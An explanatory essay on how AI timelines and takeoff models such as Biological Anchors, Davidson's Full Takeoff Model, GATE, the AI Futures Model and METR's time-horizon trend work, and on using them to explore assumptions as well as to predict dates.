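# Using AI timelines and takeoff models to explore assumptions rather than to predict dates

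## Two ways to use a model of AI progress

Quantitative models of AI progress are sets of equations that use things people can measure or guess today, such as how much computing power AI companies buy, to estimate when AI will gain some future ability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that such models now shape expectations in research, industry and government. Most readers know these models by their median year for some milestone, which is the year by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having been reached, according to the model.

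The predicted year can depend heavily on a single parameter. Thomas Kwa is a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa writes that changing one of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, one of the best-known models of AI progress, could move the arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa also suspects that nobody can estimate this parameter precisely, because the quantity it represents is too poorly defined.

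Someone with a model of AI progress can choose the most reasonable value for each input and report the resulting date with a margin of error. Or they can run the model hundreds of times under different assumptions, find out which ones change the date, and plan with that in mind. People who build and read these models disagree about which use is better.

### What goes in and what comes out

A timelines model estimates when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A takeoff model estimates how fast AI improves once it nears or passes such a level, such as the full automation of AI research. Some models do both, including the one described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025.

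The model's inputs include the growth of a leading company's computing power and research staff, the speed at which AI's coding ability improves, and the rate at which new research ideas become harder to find. The model turns these into a trajectory, on which the group marks milestones. The timelines part runs up to the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The takeoff part measures how long it then takes to reach an AI that makes all human AI researchers obsolete, and then superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. In December 2025, with the settings of the project's Eli Lifland, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 43% chance that it would within three. In some runs, progress stopped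 accelerating until more computing power became available. The boundary between timelines and takeoff is partly a convention, and Kwa measures takeoff from a later milestone, the superhuman researcher.

Kwa's own model is smaller, with eight parameters, and easier to follow. In it, human researchers do only the tasks that AI cannot yet do. If AI handles half of the tasks, the humans can concentrate on the other half and finish it twice as fast; if AI handles nine tenths, they can finish the rest ten times as fast. The extra labour improves the software, better software automates more tasks, and growing computing power helps drive this loop. The output is the year in which AI can do 99% of AI research and development.

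A parameter is a number used as an input to a model, such as the share of AI research and development that AI could already do in January 2026, which Kwa estimates at 25% to 50%. A structural assumption is a choice about the form of the model. In Kwa's equations, automation approaches 100% but never reaches it. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding levels off above 100%, by default at 105%, so AI does all the coding once it is capable enough. No values of Kwa's eight parameters would make automation reach 100%. A run is one calculation with a complete set of parameter values and structural assumptions.

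### How a Monte Carlo simulation turns guesses into dates

Nobody knows the right parameter values, so modellers usually run a model many times with different ones. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the modeller gives each parameter a range and a probability distribution over it. Kwa used triangular distributions, in which values at the peak are the most likely and the probability falls in a straight line to zero at either end. The computer draws a random value for each parameter, runs the model, records the year in which automation passes 99%, and repeats the process with new draws. The curve of dates shows the share of runs that have passed 99% by each year, and the median is the year by which half of them have. Kwa's graphs show 40 runs, most of which pass 99% in the early to middle 2030s. The median is 2032.

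One parameter shows how a range of guesses becomes a range of dates. It sets how much effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) must grow to raise automation from 50% to 73%. Kwa's range works out to about 4.5-fold to 67-fold. By Kwa's figures for early 2026, computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that pace, the step takes seven months at the low end of the range and about twenty at the high end, so a run that draws a low value can finish it about a year sooner than one that draws a high value.

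Kwa calls the assumptions behind the ranges "basically educated guesses", collected from other timelines models and from asking around. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that only some of its parameter values rest on data and the rest are intuition. The equations turn these guesses into a curve of dates. If 10% of the runs pass the mark by 2029, that implies a 10% chance in the real world only if the ranges, their shapes and the equations are all about right. The results also depend on how the parameters are linked. Kwa draws the underlying quantities independently, while the AI Futures Project ties progress in coding to progress in research judgement, which is one reason early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together in its runs.

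A simulation also varies only what the modeller lets vary. Even if Kwa did 40,000 runs instead of 40, AI would not fully automate the work in any of them.

### Prediction and exploration

The debate over how to use models like these began before they existed. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992), Steven Bankes, a RAND researcher working for the US Army on how to value military intelligence, asked why some large computer models succeed and others fail. Critics blamed size or poor software, but Bankes pointed out that digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions were huge, ran on fairly primitive tools and worked very well. The difference was that engineers could check these models by experiment, whereas nobody can fight World War III several times to test a combat model.

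In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Bankes distinguished two ways to use models. Consolidative modelling, or more plainly "predictive use", combines what people know into one model and treats it as a stand-in for the real system, so that its output serves as a prediction. Exploratory modelling uses "computational experiments to assist in reasoning about systems where there is significant uncertainty".

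A tide table is an everyday example of predictive use. Its makers combine the known motions of the Moon and Sun with records from the harbour, and they can compare their predictions with the actual tide twice a day. A skipper can look up one number and use it to decide when to sail.

A couple who want to borrow $300,000 over thirty years and can spare $1,800 a month could use a spreadsheet in an exploratory way by entering different interest rates. The monthly payment is about $1,430 at 4%, about $1,610 at 5%, just under $1,800 at 6% and nearly $2,000 at 7%. The couple learn, without forecasting interest rates, that they can't afford the loan if the rate goes above 6%. That is a good reason to look for a fixed rate or a cheaper house.

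For Bankes, each run in an exploratory study is an experiment on the model that shows what result follows from a given set of assumptions. The full set of runs, called the ensemble, may come from one model with many parameter settings or from several models with different structures. Bankes wanted both kinds of variation, because when nobody can test a model against the world, it isn't safe to draw a conclusion without looking at the alternatives. The main result of an exploratory study is how the output changes with the inputs. In predictive use, the same analysis supplies the error margin, and modellers often treat it as a chore for the end.

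A single model run can be useful on its own. Bankes noted that one plausible model can overturn a mistaken common-sense belief. For example, in most of Kwa's runs, research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035, yet AI never does every part of the research in any run. Those figures may be wrong as forecasts, but someone who believes AI cannot transform AI research until it can do every part of the job would still have to explain which of Kwa's assumptions they reject.

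Used this way, a computer helps people work through the details of an argument but doesn't make the argument more convincing. Bankes compared it to a blackboard for this reason.

Exploratory use is meant for deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of the outcomes. AI progress meets all three conditions. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more, at that stage, than evidence about any parameter. The probabilities are largely guesses, as the people who supplied them acknowledge. As for the value of outcomes, Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still weigh security risks against innovation differently.

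### The case for forecasting anyway

Professional forecasters have good reasons to continue despite these problems. Someone has to decide how fast to build safeguards, and a decision made without an explicit forecast usually relies on an implicit one. The AI Futures Project argues that a model at least makes the reasoning explicit, so that others can criticize it and correct it with new data. Deferring to experts is not much of an alternative, because the median date in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone. Some of the models' inputs are also useful for prediction. Sarma and colleagues, who are cautious about dates, grant that trends in computing power follow from hardware economics and have real predictive value in the near term.

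The forecasters can also point to some agreement between methods. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive in three ways: from the length of tasks AI can complete, from how much AI speeds up software engineers, and from AI companies' revenue. The three dates were close together, which surprised the group and is mildly encouraging. However, the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they admit that they may have unconsciously leaned towards the answer they already held.

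The opposing view is that these models cannot support forecasts at all and are more useful for laying out assumptions. AI has never automated AI research before, so there is little to test the models on. Their dates also change often. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, moved from 2027 in January 2025 to 2028 a month later and the end of 2029 by August.

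A larger surprise followed in the other direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from new METR estimates that AI had already sped up progress at the AI company Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November 2026 at under 4%. They all now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

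I think that episode partly supports both sides. The miss is evidence that the model's spread of outcomes was too narrow, as critics of forecasting would expect. But the miss is visible only because the group had published a number in advance. Using a model just to explore assumptions never produces such a visible error, which is a real disadvantage of that approach.

### One model, both uses

The AI Futures Model is used both to predict dates and to explore assumptions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and also invited readers to enter their own parameter values and explore other futures. After the November surprise, Lifland and colleagues left the model unchanged and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration. In those runs, the median date for the superhuman researcher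 was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026. The exercise is exploratory if it is read as showing what follows from a given acceleration, but the group also used it as one input to a forecast.

A set of models can also be used either to explore assumptions or to make a forecast. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, recommends keeping several models side by side because the uncertainty is so deep, and then suggests averaging their results. Comparing the models shows where they disagree, but averaging them produces a forecast, which requires justifying the weight given to each model.

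Edmonds, Le Page and colleagues (2019), in *Different Modelling Purposes*, warn against talking about a "predictive model" as if something in the code made it predictive. They write that a kitchen knife may shape wood but a chisel does it much better, and that a tool presented as good for both jobs has to be shown to work for each. For prediction, they want a model to have anticipated, in several cases, data that its makers did not know at the time, and to come with guidance on when to rely on it.

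An exploratory study does not need a record of accurate predictions, but the modellers need to show that their ranges cover what informed people believe, that they tried model structures other than the one they favour, and that sound reasoning supports their conclusion. If they then quote the median of their runs as the likely date, they are using the model to predict, and they need to give readers the evidence that prediction requires.

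## How the compute-based models work, and what moves them

Computing power is a convenient starting point for a model of AI progress because it can be measured. The computation used in a training run, the process in which an AI system learns from data, is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the time they run. Compute-based models assume that AI gets more capable as this total grows and as better algorithms use it more efficiently. They estimate how much training computation would be enough for AI to do the work people do, and when somebody will be able to pay for it.

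The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote *Biological Anchors* in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Its model compares two amounts of computation over time. The amount needed to train human-level AI falls as researchers find better algorithms, while the amount anyone can afford for a single training run rises as chips get cheaper and budgets get bigger. Human-level AI becomes possible when the affordable amount reaches the amount needed.

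Let R be the computation needed with 2020 algorithms and C the largest run in 2020. If the largest run grows by a factor g each year and algorithms improve by a factor a, the lines cross after t years, where

t = log(R / C) ÷ log(g × a)

R is the weak point. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, calls it the most subjective of the model's inputs. Cotra estimated it by comparison with living brains. The lowest estimate was based on the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and the highest on the computation performed by all the brains that evolution went through to produce it. For other estimates, Cotra assumed a network about as large as a brain and varied how long it had to process each training example. If a few seconds is enough, training takes fairly little compute. If each example takes months, training could need 10³⁸ FLOP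 or more. Cotra spread probability across these estimates, left some for the possibility that no amount would be enough, and got a median date of about 2050.

A simplified calculation, which starts from GPT-3 and holds all growth rates constant, shows what moves the date. In the slow case, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years and algorithmic efficiency doubles every sixteen months, both figures that Davidson cited in 2023. Budgets double every two years, which is an illustrative guess. Together these make effective compute grow about threefold a year. The fast case uses Kwa's figure for early 2026, thirteenfold a year.

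| Computation needed with 2020 algorithms | Threefold growth a year | Thirteenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 2045 | 2031 |
| 10³¹ FLOP | 2035 | 2027 |

The inputs in the table interact. Cutting the compute requirement by a factor of 100,000 brings the date forward ten years if growth is slow but only four if it is fast, so how much the brain comparison matters depends on how fast compute grows. None of these dates is a forecast, and the fast case surely overstates growth in the early 2020s.

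Cotra's own median had moved from 2050 to 2040 by 2022. A few months later, Davidson listed several reasons to expect AI sooner than people had a few years earlier. Software was improving faster, investment would probably accelerate once AI could do useful work, and AI would help with the research. Davidson also expected that by 2035 there would be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI systems. Letting weaker systems use that computing power to think for longer could by itself shorten the timeline by about five years, if the requirement was 10³⁶ FLOP. The brain comparisons have held up better than the date, and some people now treat them as a bound on the requirement instead of an estimate.

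### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson, who also worked for Open Philanthropy, kept Cotra's two lines but changed what moves them. Algorithms in Cotra's model improve at a steady rate no matter who works on them, whereas progress in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) depends on how much money and labour go into research. In his model, AI supplies part of that labour before it can do every task.

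The central quantity is the effective compute of the largest training run. The full report, published by Open Philanthropy, defines it as the product of three things:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is the product of software (the quality of the algorithms), the computing power each dollar buys, and the budget. Because the three multiply, their exponential growth rates add. If, in a year, software improves 2.3-fold, each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power, and the budget doubles, effective compute rises about sixfold.

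Davidson took the equations for software and hardware from semi-endogenous growth models in economics. In these models, discoveries get harder to make as a field advances, so steady progress takes a growing research effort. A parameter called the returns to research sets how quickly they get harder. Davidson's best guess for software was 1.25, which means that each doubling of cumulative software research doubles software quality 1.25 times, a gain of about 2.4-fold. With returns of 2.5, the gain would be about 5.7-fold. If budgets stay flat, progress slows, because a field with ten years of constant effort behind it needs ten more years to double its total research and another twenty to double it again.

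Benjamin Hilton, commenting on Davidson's post, doubted that these growth models have enough evidence behind them to be very informative about AI. Davidson replied that when research spending grows at its recent pace, the model gives the same answer as extending the trend. The two differ only when spending grows faster, and Davidson knew of no better method for that case. The simulations used a wide range for the returns to research because the historical relationship might not hold. The range accounts for uncertainty about the size of those returns, but every run still used the same kind of equation.

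The other change concerns automation. Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could readily do 100%. "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable and would take less than a year to set up. Takeoff measures what AI could do, and adoption can be much slower. Davidson guessed that takeoff would last about three years, but that businesses would take about ten to go from using AI in 20% of tasks to using it in more than 95%, if the AI is safe to use.

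Davidson's best guess was that the finish line takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the starting line. The model fills in the percentages between them, so AI takes over research tasks gradually and sets off the same kind of loop as in Kwa's model. Davidson expected research to go about 1.3 times as fast with 20% of AI research tasks automated, and about 1.8 times as fast with 40%. In the simulations, the loop made takeoff about 2.5 times shorter.

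The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a Monte Carlo simulation that gave a median date of 2045 for AI that can do all cognitive work. The median takeoff lasted 3.6 years, counting only runs in which such AI arrives before 2100. Davidson then adjusted the results for things the model leaves out, such as sudden jumps in ability, and called the adjusted probabilities "not robust".

### What moves the Full Takeoff Model

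Davidson calls the gap between the two lines "probably the biggest determinant" of takeoff speed. He thought that effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and might grow a hundredfold. At those two rates, crossing a gap of 10,000 would take 5.7 years or two years, and crossing a gap of 10 would take seventeen months or six months.

A gap of 10 is not absurd. Human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and training a network three times as large takes about ten times the computation. If chimpanzees could not do 20% of human tasks however well they were taught, a tenfold increase might be all that separates AI that can do 20% of tasks from AI that can do all of them. The argument for a larger gap is that AI has unusual strengths, such as memorising huge amounts of text and never getting tired, so it may do a fifth of the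 economy's tasks long before it can do the rest. Davidson noted that language models looked likely to master some tests with about 10,000 times less training computation than others, and expected tasks across the whole economy to vary even more. The chimpanzee argument ignores this variation because it treats intelligence as a single scale, with animals and machines gaining abilities in the same order. The gap someone chooses depends mostly on which of these arguments they believe.

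Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where anyone can change the settings of Davidson's model and see the results. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, wrote the model's code and ran the simulations. The site includes an analysis of which parameters matter most, though Epoch AI calls it "superficial".

The total computation needed for full automation also has a large effect. Davidson's median was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which was high compared with many other people's guesses. One commenter on the post thought that most AI safety researchers would say between 10²⁹ and 10³³. Davidson worked out how the probabilities would change with a median of 10³¹:

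| Length of takeoff | Median requirement 10³⁶ | Median requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 40% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 70% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 90% |

This is because the 20% line was still some way off in early 2023, when Davidson thought AI could not readily do even 1% of the economy's tasks. If full automation is close, the gap between the 20% line and full automation must therefore be small. For the same reason, Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years without a requirement of at least 10³⁸ FLOP.

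The requirement moves the date even more clearly. Epoch AI ran a second simulation that differed only in using lower values for the requirement, with a median of about 10³¹. This moved the median date for full automation from 2045 to 2033. The date from either simulation therefore depends mainly on a guess about how hard it is to build such an AI.

Estimates of takeoff speed also depend on which milestones mark the start and end of takeoff. Davidson expected AI to take over AI research earlier than the rest of the economy, so research would already be speeding up when AI could do 20% of the work in the whole economy. If takeoff in the same modelled futures is instead measured from when AI can do 20% of AI research to when it can do all of it, the chance that it takes under one year falls from about 25% to about 10%, and the chance that it takes under three years falls from about 50% to about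 30%.

In these models, a narrower gap in difficulty between useful AI and full automation can make takeoff faster but full automation later. With the difficulty of full automation held fixed, Davidson found that shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three. When the gap is narrow, useful AI arrives later and has less time to help with the research.

That makes it harder to interpret an experiment by Kokotajlo, who commented on the post the day it appeared. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, raised the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5 and cut the gap from 10,000 to 100. In that run, AI did 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway progress began in mid-2028. This matched a story Kokotajlo had written in 2021, but the match is weak evidence because the story assumed the same requirement. The run also changed three inputs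 at once. If Davidson's finding holds, the smaller gap alone would have delayed the runaway progress, so the other two changes must have more than made up for it.

Both computing power and algorithms improved faster after 2023 than the model's settings implied. Forecasters who put in the newer data by late 2025 got median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, more than a decade earlier than the original median. One of the biggest revisions is to the rate of software progress. The figures Davidson cited in 2023 imply that algorithms for recognising images became 1.7 to 2.3 times as efficient each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts the results of many AI tests on one scale and estimates a gain of about sixfold a year.

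In Cotra's model, updating this input means changing one growth rate. In Davidson's, a modeller has to decide why progress was faster. If the returns to research are higher than 1.25, fast progress can continue for a long time. If companies spent more on research than expected, progress will slow when spending does. Both explanations fit past progress but give different dates.

### GATE

The Full Takeoff Model assumes that spending on AI will rise faster once enough powerful people notice what AI can do, but it does not properly explain why companies invest. Davidson called this a significant weakness and said Epoch AI was working on a model that would treat investment as a choice.

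That model is *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. It has three modules that feed into each other. The AI development module calculates how much effective compute results from spending on chips, data centres and research, and assumes that expanding quickly costs extra. In the automation module, the effective compute used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and the effective compute used for running the trained systems determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them. The macroeconomic module combines digital and human labour with buildings and machines to calculate the economy's output. People consume part of this output and invest the rest, and the share invested in AI goes back into the first module.

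In *GATE*, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest, aiming to maximise the value of everyone's consumption over time. *GATE* uses a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about competition between AI companies. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how AI will develop, so a run shows how much would be worth investing if everyone knew this in advance. Real investors do not know, and companies in a race may spend more than a careful planner would.

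Two optional additions relax this. In one, the planner is unsure how much computation automation will require and learns along the way, which should make investment more cautious. In the other, the planner ignores some of the benefits that research brings to the rest of society, and so invests too little. Users can also choose between two extreme assumptions, that all workers whose tasks AI takes over move smoothly to the remaining tasks or that they all leave the workforce for good.

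*GATE* comes with an online sandbox where users can change the returns to research, the limits on chip efficiency, the computation needed for full automation and many other settings. This is close to what Bankes meant by a computational experiment, and the stated aim is to help people explore a wide range of scenarios. The paper also says that users can "calibrate expectations" about when automation will happen, which is a predictive use.

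The paper lists several limitations of its model. The model leaves out data, although AI systems cannot learn without it. It treats progress in algorithms as one number, so it can't represent improvements that help more at some scales than others. The set of tasks in the economy is fixed, so no new kinds of work appear. Only AI raises productivity. These assumptions are part of the model's structure, so changing the sandbox settings will not show how much they matter.

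With its median settings, *GATE* gives 2034 as the date for AI that can do everything people can. A higher estimate of algorithmic progress would bring that date forward, since each dollar would buy more effective compute. Actual spending by AI companies is harder to use as an input, because the model's planner decides how much to invest. It would be better to compare that spending with the planner's choices. A large difference would suggest that one of the model's assumptions about investors or technology is wrong.

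### When the compute estimates are too high

All three models require an estimate of how much computation AI companies use, which the companies rarely disclose. Outsiders estimate it from chip purchases, prices and the speed of the finished AI systems. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said that these estimates had usually been too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some among the most capable in the world. Kaplan said that better algorithms had been the dominant cause of progress in recent years, but described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

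According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the total includes the later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who had estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one group of Claude models, halved an estimate of the number of chips used to train them. Nesov also pointed out that "most" allows for the largest Claude models having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

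In a model like Cotra's, the correction has a small effect on the forecast. If the largest training run was a third as big as people thought, and effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, the forecast date becomes about five months later. The correction changes what people believe about the past more than it changes the date.

Suppose a modeller judges from test results that effective compute rose 1,000-fold in three years, and believes that training runs grew 27-fold. Algorithms must then have improved 37-fold, or 3.3-fold a year. If training runs grew only ninefold, algorithms improved 111-fold, or 4.8-fold a year. Both estimates fit the past equally well because the total is the same. But if a chip shortage stops training runs from growing and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, another 10,000-fold increase in effective compute takes 7.7 years under the first estimate and 5.9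 under the second. A forecaster who believes the second estimate should worry less about chip supply and more about how fast AI can improve its own algorithms.

That calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace without more computing power, which is doubtful because researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. So Anthropic's total use of computing power was growing quickly even though most of its training runs stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.

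*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. By that formula, quadrupling research compute with the same labour speeds up progress 1.9-fold. If the formula is roughly right, a model that counts only the largest training run misses one of the main ways computing power now matters. Cotra's model has this problem because its algorithms improve at a fixed rate, however many experiments researchers can run.

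Kaplan's figures also raise doubts about measuring ability with a single number. Much of the recent progress came from the trial-and-error stage of training, so a measure of the first stage alone would miss it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability.

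Modellers cannot yet replace the old assumptions with precise new ones. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), noted that Anthropic did not say which algorithms it had used or how much each had contributed. These details matter because some algorithms help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If much of the recent progress came from such algorithms, part of the apparent improvement in software is due to bigger runs and would stop growing when they did. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time. Kaplan's statement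 fits that guess but does not confirm it, since Anthropic's training runs could have grown a great deal and still stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP.

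## How the models based on trends and research automation work, and what moves them

The models of Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI all need an estimate of how much computation human-level AI would take, and comparisons with brains leave that estimate very uncertain. Another group of models extends the trend in AI's test results to the point where AI could take over a given job, usually software engineering at an AI company. These models still include effective compute because it drives the trend.

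### METR's time-horizon trend

The test results that these models use most come from METR. METR gives AI systems a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. AI tends to fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to each system's results that shows how its success rate falls with task length. The system's time horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%. The AI Futures Project uses the 80% horizon, which is shorter.

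In March 2025 the best systems had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with results on a new set of tasks, some of them much longer. The best systems could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of those tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

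METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original trend took people eight hours or less. A larger set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours when it came out, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

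An error in the level of the horizon matters less for a forecast date than that interval suggests. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to include the uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 would shift the forecast date by a little over four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that could change the doubling time.

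Some doublings of task length add more difficulty for AI than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of thirty, so going from a horizon of three minutes to one of thirty is much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly in step with the number of doublings. This supports extending the recent part of the trend, but AI's rate of progress while it crossed the easy range is a poor guide to its rate now.

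A harder objection is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work grow as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap puts them about a year and a half behind. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October. If that continues, the delay will get longer every month.

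### From a time horizon to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 used METR's trend mainly to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. The modeller sets this requirement by guessing what horizon such an AI would have and how much additional effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes. The rest of the model calculates when the leading company will reach that level, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for the help that AI gives its own developers.

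The horizon an Automated Coder would need is hard to guess. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough, or whether a horizon of a hundred years would be needed. The two are about ten doublings apart, or nearly three and a half years of progress at four months per doubling. Kokotajlo's guess at the time was a three-year horizon. By April 2026 Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, had lowered it to one year, and the AI Futures Project had shortened its estimates of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's case.

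Lowering the required time horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months. Changing the doubling time has a larger effect. Going from a horizon of one hour to one of 2,000 hours, a working year, takes eleven doublings, which is five years at 5.5 months per doubling and three years and eight months at four.

This arithmetic assumes that every doubling is equally hard. The AI Futures Project thinks later doublings will probably be easier. It argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite. A plain exponential never reaches infinity, so the trend would have to become faster than exponential at some point. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, eleven doublings take about 27 months instead of 44, and the horizon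 becomes infinite after 40. The AI Futures Model applies the same principle to the effective compute each doubling needs, rather than directly to time. Kwa says that changing the rate at which doublings get easier can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

With the trend bending upwards, Kokotajlo's settings gave an Automated Coder in 2029. Switching to a plain exponential, with everything else unchanged, moved the date to 2034. But when Kokotajlo also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the plain exponential gave 2030. So the shape of the curve changes the date by five years if progress continues at the slower pace, and by perhaps one year if it continues at the faster one. Kokotajlo added that holding everything else fixed may be a mistake, because someone who believes in a plain exponential is interpreting horizons differently and should probably choose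 a different requirement too.

The faster pace since 2024 could be the start of the upward bend, or it could come from companies rapidly expanding the trial-and-error stage of training, which they cannot keep doing once that stage takes up most of the computing power. These explanations lead to different forecasts. Kokotajlo leaned towards the second, partly because other benchmarks that nobody expects to bend upwards had also sped up, and thought a slowdown within a year or two more likely than not. Eleven months later, METR's figure of 3.6 months showed no slowdown. This counts a little against the second explanation, though companies may have had more room to expand than Kokotajlo thought.

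The date also depends on how much the model assumes AI helps with research before full automation. The December 2025 version assumed much less of this help than the timelines model behind *AI 2027* did, which is the biggest reason its dates were later.

### Research taste and self-improvement

An AI company that no longer needs human programmers can write the code for any experiment almost at once, but it may not have enough chips to run them all, so it gains most by choosing better experiments. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste, which also includes setting research directions and learning from results. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) includes Lifland's estimate that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a typical researcher.

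The model's second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste matches the best human's. This stage is short if automated coding speeds up research a lot despite the shortage of chips, AI already has good taste when the stage begins, and that taste improves quickly as effective compute grows.

Evidence about AI's research taste is thin and mixed. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation company, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff did not find any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation is closer to the open-ended part of a researcher's job, so a modeller who relies only on the P-Zero result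 is probably setting AI's research taste too high at the start of the second stage.

In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. Better AI has better research taste and gets more out of each experiment, but each improvement takes more research than the last because the easier ideas are gone. The model's outcome depends largely on which effect is stronger. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, progress can accelerate without more chips or better coding, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity.

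Suppose the amount by which AI multiplies the speed of research has just doubled, so research now goes twice as fast. The next doubling will take less time than the last one if it requires less than twice as much research, and more time if it requires more than twice as much. The ratio of the next doubling time to the last, which the project calls b, is therefore the factor by which the required research grows, divided by two.

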